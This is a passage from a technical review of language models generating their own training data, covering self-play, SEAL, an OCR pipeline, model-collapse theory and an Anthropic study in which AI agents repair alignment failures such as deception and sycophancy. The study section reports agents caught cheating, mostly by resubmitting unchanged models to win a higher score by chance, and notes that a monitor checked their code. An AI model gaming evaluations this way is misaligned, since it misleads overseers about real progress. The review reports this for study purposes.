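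When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct performed all the steps itself, its average rose from 56.6 to 57.8. With the 32-attempt figures, the gain shrank to 0.4 points, and scores on the two hardest benchmarks fell by 1.8 and 4.5 points. The model rated its own problems more generously than outside models rated theirs, and it solved nearly half of them in every attempt, so they were too easy to teach it much. An exact comparison is impossible because the starting model was different, but most of SwS's benefit seems to depend on other models writing, checking and answering the problems.

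### Rewarding data that improves the model

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, which, unlike these systems, trains the data writer on whether its examples help. The model writes a "self-edit", made up of training data and settings such as the learning rate. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. If the copy gets the right answer, training makes the model more likely to write that kind of self-edit. The model can therefore learn to write useful data even if nobody can explain what makes it useful.

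The developers tested this with Llama 3.2 1B on tasks that give a few worked examples and ask for the output in a new case. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the test tasks. Fine-tuning on self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the model was trained to write them, and 72.5% of the time afterward. A fine-tuning configuration that the researchers supplied as an upper reference did better still. The model wrote its own data both before and after that training, so the improvement from 20% to 72.5% comes from learning which data to write.

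This feedback takes a lot of compute. SEAL tries 15 self-edits for every training task, so 100 tasks require 1,500 rounds of fine-tuning and testing before the model learns anything from them. This is feasible for a model with one billion parameters, but much harder for a frontier model. Computing the reward also requires the correct output for each test example. And the researchers choose the tasks, so the model doesn't find its own blind spots.

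A later study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model or the software around it. But both studies limit it to training data and settings because the full range of programs would be too large to search and evaluate.

### Regression checks in a document reader

Xiaomi's system for reading documents is closer to ordinary product development. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that converts images of pages into text, tables and formulas. Its developers trained it on about 170 million examples, including some they generated in response to its failures.

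Eight other document-reading models transcribe each piece of a page to label it. If the three that agree best with the rest of the pool also agree closely with one another, the system accepts the most typical of their answers. If they don't, a larger model corrects the answer. It turns the proposed text, table or formula back into an image and compares that image with the original, which makes a misplaced table cell easy to see. People check some of the cases that remain unresolved.

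The search for failures then selects examples on which the eight models agree but Xiaomi's model gives varying answers. This efficiently finds errors that have a reliable correction, but it misses confident errors.

An AI agent compares the model's answers with verified ones and sorts the errors into patterns, such as mistakes with merged table cells. It rebuilds a difficult page from a template, then varies the text, fonts and layout while keeping the feature that caused the error. The developers mix the new examples with ordinary training data and fine-tune the model. They test it on a fixed set of difficult examples to see whether the errors have become rarer, and run regression tests to check whether it has become worse at anything else. The agent then accepts the training recipe, adjusts it or diagnoses the errors again. People review samples of the data and the final results.

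Before the diagnosis starts, the developers split the difficult examples by source document. They keep all pages from documents in the fixed test set, and any synthetic copies of those pages, out of the training data. Otherwise, the model could appear to have learned to read merged cells when it had only memorised one company's invoices.

The finished model scored 96.83 on a standard document benchmark, just below the top score of 96.87, set by a larger model. But the developers didn't test a version trained without the failure-driven examples, so it's unclear how much those examples contributed to the score. The model still has clear weaknesses. It extracted information from invoices correctly 65% of the time, compared with 77% for a general model with 2 billion parameters.

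### AI agents and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents control over more of the repair. The study, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, covers ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, the researchers chose a small open model that showed the behaviour and three to five benchmarks to measure it.

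Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, wrote the code and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. They could not use a stronger model to write training data, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

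The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another.

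For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise, possibly because one benchmark measures a weakness too narrowly.

The deception result shows how a model's own answers can be used to correct it. Gemma 2 2B would state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it when the user offered a tip for a more welcome answer. This is close to having knowledge but not using it. The best method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked plainly. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything it read. The method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks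 the agents were working on. Across the study, 74% of the methods used text that the target model had written.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents had a large advantage, because the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

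The repairs had side effects. The researchers rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear loss in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within the margin of error, because the test had only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. But ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance, and the regression tests were too small to detect the damage that matters.

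A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, trying to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably inflated, because the same kind of audit both guided the search and measured the result.

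This study doesn't compare targeted with untargeted data either, so it doesn't measure the effect of targeting. Its results suggest, as Rao and colleagues' do, that the training method matters more than the amount of data. Larger training sets did not produce better scores.

The approach needs a benchmark, so it does nothing about failures that nobody has described. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard to check could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. This could happen even if no agent sabotaged the research.

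### Where the outside information came from

ReverseGen's test for failure depends on the task. In all the other systems, something outside the model established that its answers were wrong:

| System | Who found the failure | Who supplied the new answers | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2LLM | An answer key | A teacher model | A retest on the original questions |
| CRAFT, and EvalTree in the same tests | A judge model applying written criteria | A teacher model | Simple filters, then 13 benchmarks |
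| PaDA-Agent | An answer key | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| APT | A judge model with reference answers | Existing datasets | Benchmarks, including general ability |
| ReverseGen | A trained proposer model | Depends on the task | Automatic scoring |
| SwS, main version | An answer key | A reasoning model's most common answer | Other models and the student's success rate |
| SwS, one model for every step | An answer key | The model's own most common answer | The model itself |
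| SEAL | Researchers, who chose the tasks | The model itself | The correct output for a test example |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Eight other models and verified answers | Templates with known content | Rules, image comparison, fixed tests and people |
| Anthropic's alignment study | Researchers, who chose the benchmarks | Mostly the target model and fixed rules | Hidden test questions and an automated audit |

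Models successfully supplied their own answers in SEAL and in Anthropic's study, where tests with known answers or fixed scoring determined which attempts to keep. When one model performed every step of SwS after the initial diagnosis, including judging its own problems and answers, it gained almost nothing.

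## What happens when a model writes its own questions and answers over many rounds?

SwS needed problems with known answers to find a model's weaknesses. Self-play is meant to work without them. One copy of a model writes problems, another copy solves them, and both train on the results. Scores usually rise for a few rounds and then fall, although the cycle can in principle run for any number of rounds.

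### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of self-play in *R-Zero* that several later systems build on. It starts with two copies of a model, a question writer and a solver. Each round has three steps:

1. **Train the question writer.** It writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The question writer's reward depends on how many of the ten answers agree with it.
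2. **Build a training set.** The question writer produces 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if between three and seven answers match the pseudo-label.
3. **Train the solver.** Reinforcement learning gives it 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other answer.

The question writer's reward is

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. A question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, 0.2 if nine agree and 0 if all ten do. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty if the question is worded like many others in the same batch.

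This reward is meant to produce questions at the edge of the solver's ability, which it answers correctly on some attempts but not others. Huang and colleagues cite a result showing that the amount the solver still has to learn from a question has a lower limit proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's chance of answering correctly. This limit is largest at p = ½.

In that result, however, p is the solver's chance of being right. R-Zero has no answer key, so its p can only measure how often the solver's answers agree. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, p is 1 and the reward is zero. Training therefore steers the question writer away from such questions, and the filter in step 2 discards any that remain. The ten tax questions that the model always got wrong in the 100-question example would never enter the training set. But a badly worded question gets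 the full reward if it splits the solver's answers evenly.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the question writer for disagreement among several solvers instead of one solver's uncertainty. A question that one solver always gets wrong could then earn a reward if another solver answers it differently, but solvers that share the blind spot would still agree.

### Letting a program supply the answer

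*Absolute Zero* (2025) gets its answers by running code. A single model writes and solves three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. If the model confidently predicts that a program will print 7 and it prints 8, running the program reveals the error.

This provides ground truth for questions no person wrote, but only when a program can check the answers. Finding a confident error doesn't guarantee that training will fix it, because reinforcement learning needs at least one correct attempt to reward. *Self-Questioning Language Models* is closer to R-Zero, since its question writer and solver learn from feedback the models produce themselves.

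Despite its reliable answers, Absolute Zero improved mathematics scores less than R-Zero did in tests by Huang and colleagues. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 46.4, while R-Zero raised it to about 49, probably because R-Zero trained the model on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained it on programming. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero did better than R-Zero with one of the four models tested, OctoThinker-3B, which scored 16.0 with Absolute Zero and 11.1 with R-Zero.

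### Early gains from worsening labels

R-Zero gained about 6.5 points on the mathematics benchmarks over three rounds. Some of that gain did not depend on training the question writer, since the solver's score rose from 42.6 to 45.0 when an untrained copy of the model wrote the questions. For the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, questions from the untrained copy accounted for 3.5 of the 5.1 points gained.

The questions became harder from round to round, and the pseudo-labels became less accurate. The same thing happened in *VisPlay*, in which He, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions about images:

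| Round | R-Zero labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | R-Zero labels correct, judged by Gemini | VisPlay labels correct, judged by ChatGLM-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 72% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 65% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 61% |
| 4 | not measured | 42% | not measured |

These are estimates because each uses another model's answers as the correct ones. The two estimates for R-Zero differ by up to 14 points, but both fall steadily.

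The solvers still improved between the first and third rounds. R-Zero's score rose from 48.1 after the first round to 49.1 after the third, even though about half the labels were wrong by then, by Gemini's estimate. It fell to 46.5 in the fourth round. In VisPlay, accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% after one round of training to 49% after three.

VisPlay's gains on outside benchmarks should be interpreted more cautiously. The average for its smallest model rose from 30.6 to 47.3, but nearly half of that gain came from one yes/no test, where its score rose from 33% to 91%. Since the starting score was below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, the model had probably learned to answer in the expected format. VisPlay also received 47,000 images from outside, which gave it varied material for its questions.

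Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of R-Zero's decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were correct. This shows that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline, but wrong labels could still be harmful, because a larger model may tolerate more of them.

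Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles. Its labels were correct 63% of the time in the first round and 33% in the third, and its score fell after the first round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

### Questions with no right answer

Some labels are wrong because the question has no right answer. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The invalid questions had faults such as missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or ambiguous definitions.

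R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 28% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. The filter selects questions that divide the solver's answers, and flawed questions tend to do that.

To test whether these invalid questions did any harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The original set had 766 valid questions and 507 invalid ones, and the second set replaced the invalid ones with repaired versions. Training on the original set barely raised the model's score, from 46.2 to 46.5, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, made the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways too.

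In a ten-round run by Li and colleagues, R-Zero's score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the last, far below where it started. By then, its majority answer was right on only 2% of valid questions, counting missing answers as wrong, so invalid questions can't explain all the bad labels.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reply "INVALID" when a question is flawed. During self-play, the solver examines each new question nine times. If most of its replies are "INVALID", the question writer receives a negative reward and the question stays out of the training set. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid. The system's highest score, 51.9, came in the tenth round.

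On a separate set of questions in the tenth round, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones but also, based on the published averages, about 40% of the valid ones. Losing valid questions is less of a problem because the question writer can always produce more.

R-Quest relies on an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled the questions that taught the solver to recognise flaws and answered the valid ones. A small share of this data stayed in the training mix in every round. It may have kept both the solver's answers and its judgement of questions from getting worse, but the experiments don't separate these effects.

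### Variations on the same question

R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to group them by mathematical task, ignoring differences in wording or numbers. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth.

R-Zero has a penalty for repetition, and removing it lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty relies on BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. It groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If 44 questions in a batch of 200 set the same task and BLEU puts them in one group, each loses 44/200, or 0.22. If different wording spreads them over 22 groups of two, each loses only 0.01. In R-Zero's fifth round, BLEU split the most common type of question into 22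 groups.

R-Quest instead has a copy of the original model compare each new question with eight others from the batch. If any of them sets the same task, the question earns no reward. If a share q of the batch sets the same task, each of those questions passes with a probability of about (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% when q is 10% and 6% when q is 30%. The chance of passing therefore falls quickly as a type becomes more common. In the fifth round, the five most common types made up 24% of R-Quest's training questions.

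R-Quest collapsed without the check for validity. Removing the check for repetition led to a slight decline in later rounds, but the score stayed above its starting point. Comparing each question with 16 others made the questions more varied but lowered the score, perhaps because it ruled out harder versions of useful problems.

### When there is nothing new to learn

A model can get worse even when its labels are correct. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a basic training loop for 15 rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the ground truth. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth.

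The model's answers also became less varied. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 75% of the problems at least once in the fourth round and 56% in the last. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues argue that once a round contains nothing new, training keeps reinforcing the solutions the model already produces most often and suppresses rarer correct ones.

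This explains the loss of variety better than it explains the fall in single-attempt accuracy, because training on correct answers would normally raise that accuracy. The set-up may also have contributed, since the loop lacked R-Zero's protections and the study lists a learning rate ten times R-Zero's.

Wang and colleagues use a quantity they call learnable information gain to measure how much is new in each round. They train a small language model with 160 million parameters on the questions and answers from one round, then test how well it predicts the text from the next. A text's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the small model gives each word or word fragment, so unfamiliar text scores higher.

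gain = average cost of the new round − average cost of the previous round

If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, this equals

gain = KL(new ‖ previous) + H(new) − H(previous)

The KL divergence measures how much the new text differs from the old, and the entropy, H, measures how varied each round's text is. If the previous round has an average loss of 1.20, the gain is 0.30 when the new round's average loss is 1.50 and 0.02 when it is 1.22. Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

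Wang and colleagues tested this on their basic loop and five published methods. STaR trains a model on its own explanations that led to correct answers, SPIN trains it to tell its answers from human-written ones, and R-Diverse is a self-play method that discourages repeated patterns of reasoning. The table gives accuracy, with the round in brackets:

| Method | Best round | Round 15 | Where the gain signal stopped training |
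|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) |
| STaR | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% | 44.9% (6) |
| SPIN | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% | 46.6% (6) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% | 47.2% (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% | 47.9% (8) |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% | 48.4% (7) |

Performance rose and then fell with all six methods. The basic loop followed the same pattern, peaking in the fifth round with a Llama model and in the sixth with a Qwen model on programming tasks. But a developer can't choose the number of rounds in advance, because the peak can vary even for the same method. R-Zero peaked in the ninth round in these experiments but in the third in those by Huang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

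Stopping on the signal gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after 15 rounds. The usual method, which stops when accuracy on separate labelled questions no longer improves, gave 47.0%. The signal is therefore most useful when no answer key exists. Li and colleagues also used outside information in their main comparison of methods, because they chose the round with the best benchmark score.

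Despite its name, the measure tracks only whether text is new, so contradictory questions or new kinds of wrong answers would also raise it. It can indicate that the learning signal has run out, but it isn't designed to detect wrong labels.

The three causes of decline have different remedies. Wrong labels require a better verifier or better questions, and repetition requires a question writer that covers more types of task. A model that has learned what it can from its own output requires outside input. The causes also worsen one another. For example, a round of reworded questions leaves the model little to learn.

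Wang and colleagues tried adding outside questions after the model stopped improving. They trained one small model on text from answers the verifier had accepted and another on text from answers it had rejected, then chose new questions that resembled the rejected text more than the accepted text. The main model still produced and checked the answers. This raised the mathematics average from 53.6 to 55.7, so new questions can help even without an answer key.

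### Strong skills improve and weak ones decline

A model's average score can hide the fact that some of its skills are getting worse. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's separate skills before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. On school mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved at questions about data and money, which it already handled well, but got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak. A model that writes its own practice questions tends to write the kinds it can already answer.

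Their system, KITE, tries to counteract this. It starts with labelled questions. A language model tags each question with the skills it requires, and the model being trained attempts the questions. KITE then estimates which skills the model has mastered, using a method from educational testing called DINA. It assumes that a model with all the skills a question needs answers correctly 90% of the time, and that a model missing any of them does so 10% of the time.

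This is more informative than counting failures by topic. Suppose a question needs both algebra and scheduling, and KITE initially gives the model a 50% chance of having mastered each. If the model gets the question wrong, the estimate for algebra falls only to 36%, because the error could equally be due to scheduling. If other questions have already shown that the model can handle scheduling, the estimate for algebra falls to 10% instead. KITE treats a skill as weak if its estimate is below 30%.

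But the estimates exaggerate small differences in accuracy. If 100 questions test only one skill, a model that gets 52 right has an estimated mastery above 99.9%, while one that gets 48 right is below 0.1%. Some of the apparent split between strong and weak skills could therefore come from small differences in accuracy. Luo and colleagues call the scores a heuristic, not calibrated measurements. They didn't estimate the skills again after using KITE, so they can't say whether it repaired the weak ones.

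The model then writes questions aimed at its weak skills. To make the questions less predictable, KITE boosts lower-ranked words by multiplying each word's probability by its rank to the power 0.75. If the top-ranked word has a probability of 60% and the tenth has 2%, the top word goes from being 30 times as likely as the tenth to about 5 times as likely.

Each round produces 2,000 candidate questions, from which KITE selects 500 by uncertainty. The model answers each question ten times. KITE compares the meanings of the answers, giving more weight to those the model assigns a higher probability, and calculates an entropy score for the question. If all ten answers are identical, the score is 0. If the model gives two different answers five times each, with equal weights, the score is about 0.38. KITE discards the fifth of the candidates with the highest scores and the fifth with the lowest,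 then selects from the rest.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean the model is "confidently wrong", but their filter excludes such questions. KITE could have corrected some of these errors, which R-Zero cannot detect. In KITE, an external model, GPT-5 mini, supplies or corrects the answers, and ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model an answer it never produced itself.

After five rounds of KITE, Qwen-3-4B's average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 71.1 to 72.9. Training only on the original human data gave 71.9, so KITE's synthetic questions added about one point. Across five models, they added 0.7 to 1.0 points. Self-Instruct, which generates questions without looking for the model's weaknesses, did worse than the human data alone on all five.

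The improvement was clearest on school mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen-3-4B answered about three more questions correctly out of 198, and Luo and colleagues don't claim a significant effect. Targeting mattered in a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where removing the search for weak skills lowered the average score from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the untrained model's 43.5.

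Luo and colleagues argue that GPT-5 mini's knowledge can't explain KITE's advantage, because GPT-5 mini also labelled the answers for the competing methods. But KITE selects questions on which the model being trained is unsure, and a stronger model's answers provide more information on those questions than on easy ones. Some of KITE's advantage may therefore come from making better use of GPT-5 mini.

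In a longer run, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved on every benchmark through nine rounds, though the gains shrank. Unlike R-Zero, KITE returns to the original model each round and trains it on all the data collected so far, including the human examples. A bad round can leave poor examples in that data, but the next model doesn't start from the weights that round produced.

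## What do model-collapse results imply for self-directed data generation?

R-Zero's decline raises the question of whether any model that trains on its own output must eventually get worse. Some theorems about model collapse guarantee a decline, and others rule one out. Their assumptions differ mainly in whether older data stay in the training set and whether anything checks the new data.

### Training each model on the last one's text

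The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then prompted the model with each block of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

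The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. In later generations of the model, trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation. Those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real articles.

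Later generations of the model wrote more text that the original model was likely to write, but also some that it would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, for example, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose 1% of a model's tax questions concern foreign pensions, and each round samples 100 questions from the current model. The chance that the sample contains none about foreign pensions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the next model copies the frequencies in that sample, it gives the topic a probability of zero and can never produce a question about it again. If the topic survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round, and the chance that it is gone after two rounds is about 53%. For a topic that makes up half of the questions, the chance that a sample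 misses it is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

Larger samples reliably include the 1% topic but can still miss rarer ones. R-Zero generates 8,000 questions per round, and a topic that accounts for 1 in 10,000 questions would be missing from a random sample of that size 45% of the time.

Variety can also shrink when no topic disappears. Suppose a model represents the difficulty of its questions with a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each round draws 100 values from the curve and refits it by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. This method measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sampled values overall as the true average is. Each round therefore keeps only 99% of the variance on average, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds (0.99^100 again). Most runs keep less, with a median of about 13%, because a few runs with unusually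 high variance pull up the average.

A standard correction removes the 1% loss, so the average variance across runs stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run. Random rises and falls don't cancel, since a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. With 100 samples per round, the median run has about 36% of its starting variance after 100 rounds, even with the correction.

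Both examples assume that each new model learns everything from one sample. A real language model can generalise to topics missing from the sample, and fine-tuning starts with weights that already encode a great deal of knowledge, so the losses should happen more slowly.

Coverage gaps are in the tail of the distribution, the part that disappears first. A model already writes few questions about these topics, and training on those questions gives its successor even fewer examples. Common ways of generating text make this worse by favouring likely words. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that even a perfect model would over-represent common text if it wrote this way.

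One proposed remedy for model collapse is to skip any word during training to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. In tests, models could then tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. The rule should also avoid reinforcing confident errors, since the model already considers those answers very likely. It should still let the model learn from a teacher's correction that the model didn't expect. But it can't bring back a topic that no longer appears in the data.

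### Keeping the original data

A developer can avoid much of this by adding each round's synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two approaches in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then writes T new answers with the same amount of noise. The next model trains either on those answers alone or on all the data so far. After n rounds, the prediction error on real data, apart from the unavoidable noise, is

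replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the errors are:

| Round | Replacing the data | Accumulating the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.163 |

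The difference arises because round i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the weights 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. Loss on test stories rose over the rounds when they replaced the earlier data with synthetic data, but stayed level or fell when they added the synthetic data to the earlier data. Generating a larger synthetic dataset each round slowed the rise but didn't stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the models needed data from outside the loop, but a person didn't have to write it.

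A model can lose rare cases even when its average error stays low. In a test on photographs of faces, accumulating the data preserved the main differences between people, but the model no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The regression bound also gives no reason to expect improvement. In the table, the model trained only on real data has the lowest error.

### A fixed share of flawed data

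Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion about mixed data. They also study linear regression, but their synthetic answers come from a source with the wrong weights. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference, excluding noise, between the synthetic source's answers and the true ones. Adding data reduces the first term but not the second.

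Suppose there are 100 inputs, the noise variance is 1, and c² is also 1. With a million real examples, the error is 0.0001. If 10% of the million are synthetic, the error is 0.0101, about 100 times as high. Even a 1% synthetic share doubles the error to 0.0002. In this theory, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero as the data grow.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 models trained on simple stories. Even moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show that.

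These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. As the synthetic share approaches 100%, the second term approaches c², the error of the model that wrote the data. More synthetic data then can't reduce the error below c², but the error doesn't keep growing either. For a targeted repair, c² matters most. A teacher that gives correct answers has a c² of zero, so by this formula it does no harm, however large its share. A confident error used as a training label adds to c², and more labels from the same source will not average it out.

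### Several meanings of "collapse"

Researchers may seem to disagree about model collapse when they are only using the term for different outcomes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Some count any rise in average error as collapse, while others require the rise to be catastrophic or unlimited. Others refer to lost variety, lost rare cases, blurred categories or invented content. One concerns whether additional data help as much as before.

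For example, one team trained an image generator repeatedly and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. (Schaeffer is an author of both papers, so his review is not a neutral judgement of that dispute.)

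The definitions can also refer to different effects within a single proof. In the Gaussian example, the variance shrinks and the curve moves ever further from the original on average. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that the growing distance comes from random drift in the curve's centre, not from the loss of its tails.

They also calculate how long it takes to reach total collapse, where only one outcome remains, when a model copies the frequencies in each sample. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. For training sets the size of the web, total collapse would take trillions of models. They therefore expect some rare cases to disappear, but don't expect catastrophic failure while developers keep real data.

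Self-play uses far smaller samples, but random loss of question types still can't explain why R-Zero's questions became so repetitive. With 8,000 questions per round, chance alone would take thousands of rounds to leave only one type, but a few types dominated by the fifth round. The main cause must be which questions the system rewards and selects, so a larger sample would not solve the problem.

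### How good does a verifier need to be?

None of these theorems includes a verifier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, add one to a problem with two possible answers. Let p now be the share of synthetic answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

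p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Above that limit, it learns the opposite of the truth. The generator's error rate is below the limit when the verifier keeps more right answers than wrong ones. If the verifier keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the generator reaches the limit when it is wrong 67% of the time.

The theorem gives such an optimistic result because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the question. With no filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50%, so a model that was right 51% of the time could train a perfect successor. Random errors cancel out over many similar questions, but systematic ones don't. If a model always gets pension questions wrong, the verifier has no right answers about pensions to keep.

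Feng and colleagues found that when Llama 2 wrote news summaries, the stronger Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 itself at selecting good ones for training. A developer should therefore measure how well a verifier separates a particular model's good and bad answers instead of relying on the verifier's general ability.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ask in *Escaping Collapse* how little curation a model needs to keep improving. Their analysis draws on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Each new classifier is trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and has to do only slightly better than chance on the weighted examples. By a standard bound, if every classifier has a weighted accuracy of 60%, the combined error on the training data falls below 1% after 231 rounds. In the paper's experiments, concentrating labelling effort on the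 hardest examples similarly helped.

This supports targeted repair, since a small amount of good information about failures can improve a model substantially. But boosting requires each classifier to do slightly better than chance however the examples are weighted, even if all the weight falls on the current errors. A model that labels its own confident errors can't meet this requirement, because it gets every one of them wrong. The theory also needs some reliable measure of quality. Curation that provides little information can be enough, but not if it is wrong in the same places as the model.

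### Converging to what the verifier knows

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, show what happens over many rounds with an imperfect verifier. In their version of linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an answer if it is close enough to what θ_c predicts. Each new model trains only on the accepted answers. Apart from sampling noise, its average squared distance from the verifier's estimate after k rounds is at most

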